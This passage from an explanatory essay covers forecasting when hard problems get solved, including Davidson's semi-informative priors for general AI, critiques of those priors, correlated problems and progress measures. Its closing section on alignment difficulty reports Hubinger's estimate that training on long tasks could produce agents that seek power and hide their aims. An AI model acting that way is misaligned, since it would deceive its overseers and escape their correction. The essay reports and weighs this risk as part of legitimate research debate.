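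But the rule makes much less sense at the start of a project. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting each month instead of each year as a trial raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

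Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose four things. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first trial, before any failures. The number of virtual successes sets how much weight this initial guess carries against later failures. The forecaster also chooses a start date for the count and decides what counts as a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures

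chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and v to 1. For a more cautious example, suppose the chance starts at 1 in 100 and 100 trials then fail. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1 in 200. With ten, it falls only to 1 in 110, and with a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1 in 1,100. Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1, mainly because the resulting changes seem reasonable to him.

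To choose a first-trial probability, he compared general AI with the past achievements and mathematical conjectures described earlier. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, which suggested a limit of about 1 in 130 a year. He then supposed that researchers in 2020 were pursuing ten such technologies. If each had a high chance of success, several should arrive every decade, which he thought unlikely. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on about 1 in 300, with a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

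With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and one virtual success, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. Davidson's low estimate therefore comes mainly from his initial guess. Researchers' failure to build general AI since 1956 is weak evidence that it is far away, except for people who had expected early success.

### From 4% to 15%

Davidson's forecast depended heavily on what he counted as a trial. Counting calendar years treats 1960 and 2020 as equally good opportunities to build general AI, although far more people were working on it in 2020. He therefore also counted, in separate versions, each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI and each 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system. A doubling is about 70 such trials, so these versions, like a log-uniform prior, give each doubling a similar weight.

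His chances of general AI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate based on researcher-years is twice the one based on calendar years because AI was growing unusually fast. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by about 11% a year for two decades, while the American research workforce as a whole had historically grown by about 4% a year. The amount of computing was growing even faster.

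To turn amounts of computing into a probability of success, Davidson had to guess how much general AI might need. In one approach, he assumed an even chance of success by the time a training run used as much computing as a human brain does in its first thirty years. In another, he based his guess on the computing done by all animal nervous systems during evolution. His colleagues put these amounts at roughly 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ operations. The two approaches still led to broadly similar forecasts, partly because he spread probability over such a wide range of possible requirements.

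For his final estimate, Davidson gave an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that general AI can't be built and split the rest equally among the three kinds of trial. He then reduced the weight on any version that had made success before 2020 seem likely. This gave an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

The forecast's 2036 deadline hasn't passed, but 8% now looks too low. By November 2026, AI systems had solved two Millennium Prize problems and hundreds of other open questions in mathematics. This is strong evidence of progress towards a system that can do virtually every kind of mental work, though it doesn't prove that any current system can.

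Davidson's framework records only whether general AI exists yet, so each year without it counts as another failure, even if AI improves enormously in that year. Davidson calculated that if general AI hadn't arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. He acknowledged that the framework leaves out partial progress, and presented the result as a starting point that people should update on other evidence.

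### What the critics said

The economist Robin Hanson (2020) reviewed a draft of the forecast in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*. He contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which set out their assumptions at the start, with papers whose "key assumptions are scattered throughout". The complaint matters because the forecast depends mostly on its assumptions. Epoch AI likewise notes that the framework relies heavily on the first-trial probability, which depends on a subjective choice of comparisons.

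*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* makes a broader criticism, accusing Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published Davidson's forecast, of letting badly reasoned timelines influence its funding. The main example is a different forecast from 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date for general AI about thirty years away. Davidson's forecast gave less than an even chance by 2100, so if Cotra's date was too late, his forecast was further off.

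Readers also objected to the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. In the comments on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one critic argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have almost no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter offered a counterexample from Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which his team tried thousands of plant materials and each new one had about the same chance of working as the last.

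The critic answered that inventors in ancient Greece couldn't have made a light bulb even if thousands of them had tried for centuries. By the time Edison began, others had been developing electric lighting for most of the nineteenth century, and the first patent was about forty years old.

These arguments are compatible if we apply them to different periods. Before the prerequisites existed, people could learn almost nothing from the number of past attempts about when someone would succeed. Once they existed, it was reasonable to model Edison's search as having a roughly constant chance of success per attempt.

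Davidson tested a related objection by modelling general AI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. In this model, success was very unlikely in the early years, but after about fifty years the yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. He assumed that nobody knows how many steps remain, so researchers might have only one left. This addresses the objection about the early years, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a new tool suddenly makes every remaining step easier.

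### Restart the count when a tool arrives

Davidson's choice of start date can account for the tools available. He defines the start date as a time before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. For general AI, he also considered 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises his highest estimates considerably, as the table above shows, because it discards 44 years of failure.

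The four-colour theorem shows how much the choice of starting date can matter. In 1975, a forecaster who applied Laplace's rule to the 123 years since Guthrie's question would have estimated a 1 in 125 chance of a proof the next year. Karl Dürre's program for testing configurations was running by November 1965, and counting only the ten years of failure since then gives a chance of 1 in 12.

The same thing happens if we count effort. In the earlier example, 100 more researcher-years after the first 1,000 had only a 1.4% chance of success. Suppose that a tool makes all the old work irrelevant and that people have so far spent ten researcher-years using it. If the upper limit is still a million, the next 100 have a chance of

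ln(110/10) / ln(1,000,000/10) = 21%

Restarting the count is easy to abuse, because enthusiasts can claim that every new tool changes everything. A forecaster should say which obstacle the tool removes, and restart the count only for the part of the goal it blocked. Stronger magnets are a good reason to reconsider when a tokamak will pass breakeven. But they don't breed tritium or protect the reactor's walls, so they are a much weaker reason to restart the count for commercial fusion power.

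Laplace's rule also overestimates the chance of success just after a restart, for the same reason it did for AI in 1956. A low first-trial probability avoids this. With an initial chance of 1 in 20 and one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 25 after five failed years since the restart, compared with 1 in 7 under Laplace's rule.

The count can also start too early. When Davidson counted from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, his estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036 fell to about 0.2%. This count treats a year of the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When he gave ancient years less weight, in line with their smaller populations or slower economic or technological growth, most of his estimates rose to between 1% and 7%.

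### Problems that fall together

If several problems are waiting for the same tool, their chances are correlated. Suppose there are ten problems, and each has a 2% chance of being solved in any year. On average, people will solve 1.8 of them in ten years, whether or not the problems are related. But the likely outcomes are very different:

| Outcome after ten years | Ten independent problems | Ten problems waiting for one tool |
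|---|---|---|
| None solved | 13% | 82% |
| Some solved but not all | 87% | 0% |
| All solved | About 1 in 24 million | 18% |

Real problems rarely fall at either extreme, but solving one should raise the estimates for others that need the same tool. After AI systems solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, forecasters had good reason to give the remaining ones a better chance than their long histories alone would justify.

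Correlation also affects how much evidence the failures provide. Suppose ten problems have each gone unsolved for ten years. If a forecaster treats these as 100 separate failures, Laplace's rule gives each problem a 1 in 102 chance of being solved next year. But if all ten problems need the same tool, there are only ten failures to count, one for each year the tool didn't arrive, and the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance.

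The chance of reaching a goal with several parts depends on whether the parts are independent. If four parts each have an independent 50% chance of being finished by some date, the chance of finishing all four is 6%. If one tool would finish all of them, the chance could be as high as 50%. Davidson tried a version of his model in which general AI needs several independent achievements. He conceded that assuming independence was fairly unrealistic, because it stops a forecaster who has seen the other parts turn out to be easy from learning that the last may be easy too.

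### When a progress measure helps

When people can tell what fraction of the work is complete and how fast that fraction is growing, Davidson recommends extrapolating from those figures instead of from the amount of effort already spent. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, which has risen at a fairly steady rate.

Following the trend in a number is useful only if the number is closely tied to the goal. A good test is whether reaching some value would itself achieve the goal. A high enough GDT_TS score means that a predicted protein structure is accurate, so the trend in scores was worth following. But proving the four-colour theorem for maps with up to a given number of regions could not prove it for all maps, however large that number was. Similarly, fusion engineers could reach a high triple product and still not have a power plant.

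Counting completed steps can be just as misleading. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may account for almost all the difficulty. Suppose nine of a project's ten parts take 10 researcher-years each and the last takes 10,000. Researchers who have finished the first nine may report that the project is 90% complete, but they have done less than 1% of the work.

### How hard is AI alignment?

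Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, use similar estimates of difficulty. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a chart on which the problem could be trivial or as hard as the steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme, or P versus NP. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a later attempt to place alignment on this scale, includes a category called "Shades of Impossible".

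The problems on the chart differ in kind as well as in the effort they require. Apollo's engineers had an enormous amount of work to do, but they knew roughly what they had to build. Nobody knows of a way to settle P versus NP, so more work of the existing kind might achieve nothing. A log-uniform prior therefore suits problems where effort is the main obstacle better than problems where an idea is missing.

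Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that success so far is weak evidence against this, because developers have faced only the easy version of the problem. People can still read what current models do and correct the bad behaviour they find, but they may not be able to do that with a system much more capable than they are.

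Hubinger set out three dangers in early 2024. He gave a 5–10% chance that initially training a larger model to predict text would be enough to cause catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because developers had made models much larger without the problem appearing. His greatest worry, at 20–25%, was that training AI on long real-world tasks would produce agents that seek power and hide their aims. He could infer almost nothing from the absence of such agents, because developers had done little of that training.

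In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly says that people are still working "on easy mode". AI's success in mathematics doesn't remove this difficulty. A computer can check every step of a proof, however clever the system that wrote it, but nobody has a comparable check for an AI system's aims.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more optimistic, arguing that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, just as engineers build a better bridge after one collapses. This is a good reason to expect steady progress while failures are visible and do limited damage, but Hubinger worries that later failures may be neither visible nor limited in the damage they do.

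Estimates of difficulty can also help people decide what to work on. In Cotton-Barratt's model, extra effort changes the outcome only if the problem needs more work than others will do anyway, but not so much that the extra effort still falls short. The best difficulty to plan for therefore isn't always the most likely one. Olah makes a similar case for working on alignment problems of medium difficulty, where more research might raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%.

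A reply to *Broad timelines*, an essay that argues for spreading belief over many possible dates for advanced AI, applies this reasoning to time. Its writer largely agrees with the essay but thinks most people should still plan for AI to arrive soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now and because it is easier to prepare for a near future that still resembles the present.
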